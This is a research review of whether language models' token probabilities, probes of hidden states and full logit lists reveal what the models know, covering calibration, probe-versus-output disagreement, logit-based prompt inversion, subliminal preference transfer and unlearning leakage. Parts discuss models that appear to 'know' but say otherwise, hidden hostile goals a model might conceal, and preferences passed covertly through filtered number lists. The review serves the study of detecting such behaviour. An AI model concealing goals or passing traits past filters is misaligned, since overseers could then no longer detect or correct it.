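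A model could also be calibrated because it imitates a calibrated speaker. If a weather forecaster is right 70 percent of the time when she says "70 percent", a model that reproduces her forecasts from memory will be calibrated too, without estimating the weather itself. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their tests don't distinguish the truth from what people say.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes an experiment with models trained to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. It compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average score was 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on questions that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that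 only A got right. The scores therefore contain some information about the particular model, but the differences are small, at about 0.06 and 0.07. Much of the score may reflect how hard a question is for models in general.

P(IK) also responded to evidence, as a credence should. The score for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame rose from 18 to 78 percent when the prompt included an article with the answer. This is better evidence of something like a credence than calibration is, because copying a fixed level of confidence would not produce the change. But P(IK) comes from an extra output that the researchers trained for this purpose, so the result doesn't show that ordinary token probabilities behave this way.

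Poor calibration is equally weak evidence that a model lacks a credence, because a constant bias towards "Yes" can greatly increase the expected calibration error without changing the ranking of answers.

### The first token and the written answer

Many tests of what models know or think use only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the most probable letter matched the answer the model then wrote, using six assistants from 2023. On survey questions about public issues, the two differed 66.2 percent of the time in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3 percent in the 70-billion-parameter one. On MMLU, the mismatch ranged from 9.0 percent for Mixtral to 51.4 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. That Llama 2 model's accuracy was 41.0 percent by its written answers and 34.9 percent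 by its first tokens.

Some of the mismatch came from refusals. A model might rank "C" highest among the letters but begin its answer with "I", as in "I can't give an opinion". In other cases it began with a phrase such as "Sure", so the letters were ranked at a position where the model was unlikely to write any of them. The prompt format also mattered. When the prompt contained a sample answer, "C", the largest Llama 2 ranked "C" first about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

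Token probabilities do sometimes match a model's answers. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that on survey questions with fixed options, the distribution of first-token probabilities closely tracked the distribution of answers over repeated runs. That study compared whole distributions, and the model was meant to reply with a letter, which is the setting most favourable to the method. The probabilities themselves also vary somewhat between runs. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT rated the same paper twice in response to the same request, and the probability of a score of 3 was 90 percent the first time and 82 percent the second.

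With longer replies, the first token may have little to do with whether the answer is right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start solutions with each of their 20 most likely first tokens. One base model got 70 percent right when it started with its top choice and 55 percent when it started with its twentieth. The post-trained Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one first token, but it was right almost as often when it had to start with another. Its near-certainty about how to begin was therefore hardly any evidence of whether its solution would be right.

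### Confidence stated in words

A model that writes "I'm 80 percent sure" avoids several of these problems. The number applies to the claim rather than to a particular wording, and the model can give it after it has finished reasoning. GPT-4.1 stated the correct odds for the coin and the die, even though its token probabilities were wrong.

But the probabilities that models state are often too extreme. In a test in the forum post *are language models good at making predictions*, events that GPT-4 rated 80 percent likely happened 60 to 75 percent of the time, and events it rated 20 percent likely happened 35 to 40 percent of the time. Newer reasoning models have the same problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that their stated confidence falls mostly on a few high values.

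Reinforcement learning doesn't easily correct this, even if it rewards calibration. Suppose developers penalise the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like log loss, this penalty favours an accurate estimate, so a model would do best to state 60 percent on questions it gets right 60 percent of the time. But training can only reinforce what the model writes, so a model that almost never writes "60 percent" is seldom rewarded for it. Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore trained models on examples with a wide range of confidence values before applying reinforcement learning. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, this reduced calibration error and left accuracy about the same.

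Ma and colleagues kept the two goals separate. They had the model write its confidence after its solution, and rewarded the solution for being correct and the confidence for matching the model's success rate on the problem (0.625 if five of eight attempts succeed). This training reduced Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 to 0.128 and raised its accuracy as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did.

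These results show that training can make a model's stated confidence a good predictor of whether its answer is right. Developers can use this number to decide when to discard an answer or pass a question to another model, but then the surrounding system acts on the number. To count as a credence under the working definition of belief, the number would also have to guide what the model itself does, for instance by making it check its work more carefully when the number is low.

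## How much hidden states know that the output distribution does not show

If a probe of the hidden states picks the right answer and the model outputs the wrong one, the model may have known the answer and withheld it. Several groups have tested this by scoring the same answers twice, once from the output probabilities and once from the hidden states. Scoring from the hidden states does almost no better in some experiments and 50% better in others. Much of this variation comes from which measure of the output is compared with the probe.

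### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu and colleagues divided the disagreements between outputs and probe in their 2023 experiment into three kinds. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, and the probe gives "no" 0.55, they call the case confabulation, because the model's output is confidently wrong and the probe's probabilities are nearly even. If the probe instead gives "no" 0.95, they call it "deception", in quotation marks because this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another. The third kind, heterogeneity, describes a whole dataset in which the outputs are more accurate on some questions and the probe is more accurate on others.

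The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-J, the larger of their two models.

| Dataset | Outputs | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false statements) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the outputs were right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely contradicted each other with high confidence. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many in which the probe was wrong. In most disagreements, one of the two was unsure, and the probe's advantage came largely from better calibration. The averages in the last column are also evidence against the idea that the model was holding back knowledge. If the probe had found everything the model knew, adding the outputs would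 not have raised accuracy on SciQ by 2 points.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question-and-answer pairs. Its outputs then beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. So part of a probe's lead can come from its training on labelled examples rather than from knowledge that the model's outputs don't show.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

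Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made a stronger case for hidden knowledge, using open questions such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product. They define knowledge relative to a way of scoring answers. For one question, they pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

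K is similar to an AUC, but is computed within a single question. Scores based on token probabilities measure external knowledge, and scores based on hidden states measure internal knowledge. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how three methods using Gemma 2 9B scored six answers. P(True) is the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct.

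| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight correct-wrong pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Ranked by probability, "Volvo" is above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" is above none, so K is 3/8. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1. It gives "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, but this doesn't lower K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

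Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 such questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it had not come up, and had another language model judge which answers were correct. The probe, trained on 2,000 other questions, had a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four question types. The best external score was always P(True), and the probe's average lead over it was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. These are relative figures, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 percent.

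For 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Yet for 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. That figure falls to 7.2 percent if the model must also have given the correct answer a probability below 0.01. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. If the missing correct answers had been among the samples, the same method would have reached 32.0 percent.

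Because K compares answers to the same question, a probe can't score well just by detecting which questions are hard. But it may have partly learned to recognise ordinary, well-formed names, because its correct training examples were the model's own top answers, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which produces more unusual text. The correct answers that the researchers added were all well formed. The 9 percent figure is also sensitive to labelling, since one misjudged answer can turn a perfect ranking into an imperfect one or the reverse. The judge agreed with human labels more than 99 percent of the time overall, but about 9 percent of the answers it accepted as correct on questions about manufacturers were wrong.

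### A model that answered YES every time

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES to all 1,200, so it was right on exactly half. Its YES had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was therefore no evidence that a conclusion was valid.

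The hidden states did distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on 29 of 30 forms of argument and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each form. The probe's AUC was 0.964. The margin of the YES logit over the NO logit, which requires no training, had an AUC of 0.887. The model outputs YES whenever this margin is above zero. All 1,200 margins were, so the model answered YES every time, even though valid conclusions usually had larger margins than invalid ones.

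Moving the threshold recovered much of this information. When Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as YES only if the margin exceeded about 2.93, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent on argument forms they had not used to fit the threshold. A margin of 2.93 means odds of exp(2.93), or about 19 to 1, so YES needed about 95 percent of the probability shared by the two tokens. With this prompt, a 90 percent probability of YES is therefore evidence that the conclusion is invalid.

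The correction didn't require labelled examples. Setting the threshold at the median margin, using only the fact that half the conclusions were valid, also gave 81 percent accuracy. Adding four worked examples to the prompt gave the same accuracy. This moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and mostly preserved the order of the margins. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2 percent, perhaps because the extra tokens let it do more of the logic.

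The picture changed in larger models of the same family:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over the margin, calculated before rounding, shrank from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model gave worse free answers than the 4-billion-parameter one because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Its logits still ranked the conclusions almost perfectly.

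To see whether the threshold explained other failures, Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options in five models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUC of the margin changed much less. This offset from zero was already present in the 0.6-billion-parameter base model, so post-training didn't create it.

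A threshold can't fix every failure, however. When the model had to answer with an arbitrary "A" or "B", the margin's AUC in the 4-billion-parameter model fell as low as 0.03, which is a nearly perfect ranking in reverse. Someone who assumed the usual meaning of the letters would have drawn the wrong conclusion almost every time.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to distinguish three situations:

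| Situation | Logit margin | Probe | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | a different threshold |
| Concealed | near chance | ranks well | access to hidden states |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | none by reading the model |

On the logic task, the smallest model was mainly miscalibrated. The 0.076 gap between probe and margin suggests that its hidden states also held some information missing from its output, provided the probe was detecting validity and not just how plausible the conclusion sounded. A probe given only the conclusion still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when it was also given the premises, so plausibility contributed to the overall score. But the hidden states did reflect the logic, because adding the premises raised the AUC from 0.592 to 0.915 for conclusions that used the same words in swapped roles.

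Villuri and colleagues then designed a task in which a statement's plausibility was no clue to its truth. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to judge a statement about where it ends. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the coordinates alone did not reveal whether the statement was true. A probe given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES to every statement.

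On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which suggests that the model had not worked out the endpoint. The test can therefore give a low result when there is little to find. On paths of two or three moves, the margin was still close to chance at 0.587, but the probe reached 0.704. This lead of 0.118 is larger than the one on the logic task. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the logits, but the short mazes suggest that this may not hold when a model has only partly worked out an answer.

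They also list several limits. The tasks were artificial and in English, no model had more than 8 billion parameters, and a language model wrote many of the invalid conclusions. They did not edit the hidden states to test whether the offset causes the wrong answers. The narrowing gap comes from one family of models on one task, so we can't infer from it how large the gap is in the best models of late 2026.

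### Why the estimates differ

The probe's relative lead on the logic task was about 9 percent in the smallest model and 1 percent in the largest, compared with an average of 40 percent in *Inside-Out*. One difference is that the logic task's premises contained everything needed to judge a conclusion, and the answer was a single token. The questions in *Inside-Out* required a model to recall obscure facts, and the probability of an answer such as "Volvo Buses" depends on its length and wording as well as on whether it is right.

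P(True) avoids the wording problem, since it also judges a given answer with a single token. It reduced the gap but did not close it. A bad threshold can't explain the remaining gap, because K depends only on the order within each pair, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every margin. So in those three models, the hidden states seem to contain some information about recalled facts that neither wording nor a constant bias can account for, unless the probe used a shortcut.

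The choice of baseline also matters. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between hidden states after right and wrong answers, then chose the answer whose hidden state lay furthest in that direction. On a set of science questions, this method beat the output probabilities by 10 to 32 points in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. But the output score was the length-adjusted probability of each answer's text, which can penalise a correct answer for unusual wording. Armstrong and colleagues later retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

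A stricter test measures how much hidden states add to everything an outsider could observe. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a baseline from the prompt, the answer's text and form, its token probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples. Adding hidden states raised the AUC for detecting errors by about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Hidden states therefore don't always add much on open recall, although there was little room for improvement here, because in one model the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUC of 0.98.

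*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Hidden states predicted whether an answer was correct at most 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, which was within the variation between test sets. The paper distinguishes correctness from refusal, which the network must encode internally because it computes the decision to refuse. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the network need not represent it.

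These small gains are compatible with a larger gap in *Inside-Out* because the comparisons are different. A baseline that accounts for each question's difficulty can predict many errors across questions, but it can't choose between two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern early in a model's reasoning. Once the baseline included difficulty, hidden states added little across questions but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

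Bad labels can also create the appearance of hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, and first labelled the results by matching keywords. A probe predicted these labels with an AUC of 0.856, but ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, reached 0.870. When two stronger language models judged the answers instead, the share counted as correct under the strict standard fell from 15.7 to 5.5 percent. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features then reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone can see without access to hidden states.

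Keyword labels depend partly on wording, so a probe that detects wording will predict them even if it has learned nothing about truth. Testing on new examples doesn't reveal this if the same rule labelled them. Servedio (2025) raises a related concern that earlier truth probes often relied on synthetic statements that differ from text that models write themselves. *Inside-Out* is less exposed to both problems because its candidate answers were mostly the models' own and its judge compared each with a known correct answer.

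### What the full list of logits contains

All these output readings use only a few of the tokens in the distribution. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) examined how much more information the other tokens carry in *What do your logits know?*. They gave an image to three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, asked a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", and requested a one-word reply. They then trained probes to predict other facts about the image from either the hidden states or the logits for the first token of the reply.

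The table gives the accuracy of these probes for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged so that each possible value counts equally. L is the number of layers, which was between 33 and 41 in the three models. The first two columns are for computer-generated scenes, and the last is for photographs where the question was not about a person.

| Information given to the probe | Colour of the object in question | Its size | Whether the photo shows a person |
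|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Top 2L logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Top 15L logits (13L for photos) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| The same tokens, with only 20 logits visible | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The logits for "Yes" and "No" held almost none of this information, but several hundred logits held nearly as much as the best hidden state. Colour is the least surprising property to predict, because the question often names it. Probes could also predict properties that the question didn't mention, though less accurately. Even in the last column, the probe beats chance when it gets only 20 logits, the most that some commercial interfaces return. In the generated scenes, probes began to beat chance with about 100 example queries and improved little after about 5,000.

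Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show mathematically why so much information survives. The logit of token i is w_i · h, where w_i is that token's row in the unembedding matrix W and h is the final hidden state. Softmax, at temperature 1, divides every exponential by the same sum, so the sum cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

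ln p_i − ln p_j = (w_i − w_j) · h

Each such difference gives one linear equation in the D numbers that make up h, so D + 1 log-probabilities are enough to determine h if the resulting D equations are independent. Someone who knows W can recover h itself, and someone who doesn't can still recover it up to a fixed linear transformation, which loses no information.

In the Sting example, the logits for "No", "Yes" and "He" are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose h has only two numbers, and the rows of W are (0, 1) for "No", (1, 0) for "Yes" and (0, 0) for "He". The log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "He" is 1, which is the first number in h. The log-probability of "No" minus that of "He" is 2, which is the second. The three probabilities therefore determine the whole hidden state, (1, 2). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, Nazir and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 log-probabilities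 would be enough.

They used this result to reconstruct hidden prompts, a task called language model inversion. They trained a second model to write out the original prompt from the compressed log-probabilities. It recovered 24 percent of prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word from the distribution at a single step, and 47 percent from 32 steps. Prompts to a newer model, Llama 3 Instruct, were harder to recover, and the second model recovered 30 percent of them from 16 steps.

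A linear probe on the final hidden state can therefore be rewritten as a weighted sum of log-probabilities. When such a probe beats the margin between YES and NO, the information the margin misses is still in the full distribution, if we can read it precisely enough. This result doesn't cover probes on earlier layers or other token positions. Both *Inside-Out* and the logic experiment used the layer that worked best, and a network can lose information between that layer and the last one. In the image experiment, however, the last layer was usually almost as good as the best.

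### Information that is recoverable but not expressed

A distribution expresses what its tokens mean when read in the ordinary way. If YES has a probability of 0.90, for example, the distribution expresses that the conclusion follows. Information is recoverable from the distribution if some other rule can extract it, such as a threshold of 0.95 or a trained probe over 500 logits. In the logic experiment, the two logits expressed that every conclusion was valid, but an observer could use the same logits to recover which ones actually were. In the image experiment, the answer "Yes" expressed that a photo contained, say, a bicycle, and an observer could recover from the other logits whether it also contained a person.

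The next-token distribution preserves nearly all the information in the final hidden state, but this doesn't show that the ordinary reading of the probabilities is a good measure of what the model knows. An observer needs a probe to recover the rest of the information, and the objections to probes as belief detectors apply whether the probe reads hidden states or logits. In particular, the model may not use what the probe detects. For example, Fedzechkina and colleagues note that many of the image facts they recovered had no effect on the probability of "Yes".

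Anyone who claims that a model knows more than its output shows must also specify whether "output" means the written answer, the margin between two tokens, or the full distribution. The smallest logic model clearly knows more than its written answers show and slightly more than the margin shows, but the claim hasn't been tested for the full distribution.

Resetting a threshold may also require less prior knowledge than training a probe. A rough idea of how many answers should be yes may be enough to reset a threshold, but training a probe requires many similar cases with known answers, which people lack in the diamond example.

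## What a low-probability continuation does and does not show

An observer with a model's full list of logits can recover nearly everything in the final hidden state, but may still not know what a single low probability means. Suppose someone asks a model about its plans, and the model gives a threatening reply a probability of 0.1 percent. That probability might reflect something specific to this model, or any model trained on ordinary text might give the reply about the same probability.

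### Why every token gets some probability

Softmax can't produce a zero, because it takes the exponential of each logit, and exponentials are always positive. Log loss also discourages probabilities close to zero. When an unexpected token appears, the loss is 13.8 nats if the model gave it a probability of one in a million and 27.6 nats if it gave one in a trillion, and the loss has no upper limit. Reserving 1 percent of the probability for unexpected tokens adds only 0.01 nats to the loss when none appears.

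Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, therefore describe a language model's distribution as a mixture:

P_model = λ P_text + (1 − λ) Q

P_text is the distribution of real continuations, in which many tokens have a probability of zero. Q is a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. The mixture is an idealisation. One proposed reason for the hedging is that models often see each training text only once, so every training step brings text they can't fully anticipate.

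If smoothing spreads 1 percent of the probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token gets one in ten million. A token at one in a million is ten times above this background rate but may still mean little. Hewitt and colleagues' example value for λ allows smoothing to take up to 20 percent, which would raise the background rate to two in a million. Smoothing may also favour common words. If the model spreads the 1 percent according to how often each token occurs in general, a word that makes up one in a thousand tokens gets a probability of one in 100,000, whatever the context. And 1 percent is enough to give 10,000 tokens a probability of one in a million each, so someone who searches the tail for a sinister word will probably find one.

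*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which proposed top-p sampling, calls the low-probability tail of the next-token distribution unreliable and recommends cutting it off. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once smoothing led it to pick a word it had never seen in that position, it had no useful statistics for what came next, and the text turned into gibberish. Neural models generalise much better, but a continuation that begins with a very unlikely token may still be poor evidence of what the model believes or intends.

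### Errors from the output matrix

Some tail tokens get probability because the model can't avoid giving it to them. In the earlier two-number version of the Sting example, the rows of the unembedding matrix W were (0, 1) for "No" and (1, 0) for "Yes". If we add a token "banana" with the row (0.5, 0.5), its logit is always the average of the other two, so its probability is √(p_No × p_Yes). When "No" and "Yes" are equally likely, "banana" must be just as likely.

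Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the constraints are weaker, but the vocabulary is usually still much larger. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) explains the general limit, known as the softmax bottleneck. A model's log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. If the hidden state has d numbers, at most d + 1 of the table's columns are linearly independent. If the same table for real text has more independent columns than that, some of the model's probabilities must be wrong.

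Limiting how far a model underestimates tokens' probabilities also provably limits how far it overestimates them. If the model underestimates no token's probability by more than 10 percent of its true value, it overestimates none by more than 0.1, because a token can gain only the probability that others lose. A token the model puts above 0.1 must then be a possible continuation, but one below 0.1 may have a true probability of zero. In GPT-2 XL's distribution after "Taylor", some implausible tokens rank above plausible ones, so no cut-off can separate the two groups.

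Someone who has the model's output matrix, W, can sometimes prove that a low-probability token could come next. Finlayson and colleagues look for other true distributions that would have led the model to the same output. If every such distribution gives the token some probability, the token can come next, however low it ranks. The proof assumes that the model has reached the lowest loss W allows. It also concerns only which tokens can occur in text, so it can show that a low-probability token is not an error, but not that it expresses a belief.

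A similar constraint seems to apply to longer continuations. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) approximated a model's logits after one prompt by a weighted sum of its logits after unrelated prompts, some of them nonsensical. They also generated coherent replies to the first prompt this way. The probability a model gives to a threat after one prompt may therefore be partly a side effect of how the model fits other text.

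### A threatening reply at 0.1 percent

A model without a hostile goal can still give the threat a 0.1 percent probability, because its prediction averages over possible authors. If the context leaves a 1 percent chance that the speaker is a villain from a story about rogue machines, and such villains make the threat 10 percent of the time, the threat gets a probability of 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. If a model with a hostile goal would also give it 0.1 percent, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the observation does not change the odds that the model has a hostile goal.

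The same number could be strong evidence in other circumstances. Suppose 40 percent of models with the goal assign the threat a probability of at least 0.1 percent, and only 2 percent of models without the goal do. The ratio is then 20, which would raise the probability that a model has the goal from one in a thousand to about 2 percent. To tell the two cases apart, an observer needs the rate in models without the goal, for instance from a reference model. The ratio could also be below 1, because a model trained to hide a goal might assign the threat less probability than a model without the goal.

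A reply's probability also depends on its length. If each of twenty words has a probability of 0.7, the whole reply has a probability of only about 0.08 percent. A specific twenty-word threat with a probability of 0.1 percent could therefore be the reply the model writes when it always picks the most likely word. To estimate how likely the model is to make the threat, an observer needs the total probability of all its wordings, which usually means sampling many replies and counting the threats.

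### What small probabilities can teach another network

Some low-probability tokens may still be informative. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that the least probable 1 percent of tokens in a model's reasoning often included words such as "Wait" and "Perhaps", which can mark a change of direction, while the highest-entropy positions mostly held routine terms and formatting.

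Stronger evidence comes from distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher might give one image of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and the reverse for another 2. These probabilities show which digit each 2 resembles, but they are too small to affect log loss much. Raising the temperature makes them large enough to matter. At a temperature of 20, the first image's odds of "3" against "2" rise from one in a million to 10^(−6/20), or 0.50, and its odds of "7" against "2" rise from one in a billion to 0.35.

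On the test images, the teacher made 67 errors and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. Another network of the smaller size made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at temperature 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from a student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, although it had learned about them only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

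Hinton and colleagues also warned that very negative logits may be noisy, because training hardly constrains them. Their smallest students learned best at temperatures of 2.5 to 4, which give the lowest logits less weight than higher temperatures do. Each of the ten outputs in this experiment was a digit in the teacher's training data, while most of the 100,000 tokens in a language model's vocabulary are irrelevant to any given context.

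Small probabilities can also pass on facts that follow no pattern. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher network to memorise random labels, one of three for each point in a plane. They then trained student networks on the teacher's probabilities for 60 percent of the points and tested them on the rest. The students got about 50 percent of the remaining labels right, compared with about 30 percent for students trained on the labels alone. In a second experiment, small transformers trained at temperature 10 recovered all the held-out answers if they were given enough of the others. At temperature 0.1, where the probabilities are close to plain labels, they learned nothing specific to the teacher. The students recovered missing answers by reconstructing the teacher's function from many distributions, so no single probability contained a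 missing answer.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a more surprising kind of transfer, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trained on the remaining lists sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. One hypothesis is that tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of "cat" unavoidably raises the probabilities of certain numbers, much as "banana" depended on "No" and "Yes".

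Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained student models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction whose size depends on a setting called rank. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3 percent at rank 512. At rank 32, the figure fell to 12.9 percent when the test left out the system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

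In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer when they trained all the weights of small base models. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights and training data. Among students that beat every control, the typical rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were copies of the same small model and 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed.

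They then tested how much of the transfer came from the frequencies of the numbers alone. They drew new numbers at random, matching how often the teacher wrote each one. These lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in larger OLMo models. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore a shift in frequencies that a reader of the lists would not notice.

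In another experiment, students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text. The teacher's preference transferred most strongly when the loss included only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens at each position, and less strongly when it included all 50,304. With ten tokens per position, removing 43 animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. These results suggest that the preference was mostly in the probabilities of the most likely tokens, not in the far tail. However, the comparison with all 50,304 tokens is confounded, because a student can also lower a loss that ignores the other tokens by moving their probability to the top ones, which could exaggerate whatever it learns there.

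Subliminal learning shows that a model's distributions on unrelated text can contain information about a trained preference. The information is not expressed, and it takes another network to extract it. "Preference" here means only that the model tends to name a particular animal, which may not reflect anything it wants.

### Facts that return after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular information, such as private data, from a model. Developers usually test it with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that such tests can falsely indicate success because they ignore the rest of the distribution.

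Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how often a forgotten fact appears at least once in k sampled answers. If each answer has a probability p of revealing the fact, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A fact that appears in 1 percent of answers has a 72 percent chance of appearing at least once in 128 sampled answers. In one test, a model with 1 billion parameters first learned about 200 invented authors and then had to forget 20 of them. The table shows the average score per question when sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. A question scores 1 if any sampled answer implies the correct one.

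| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| After NPO, a common unlearning method | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| After BLUR-NPO, a stronger method | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| After RULE, their own method | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

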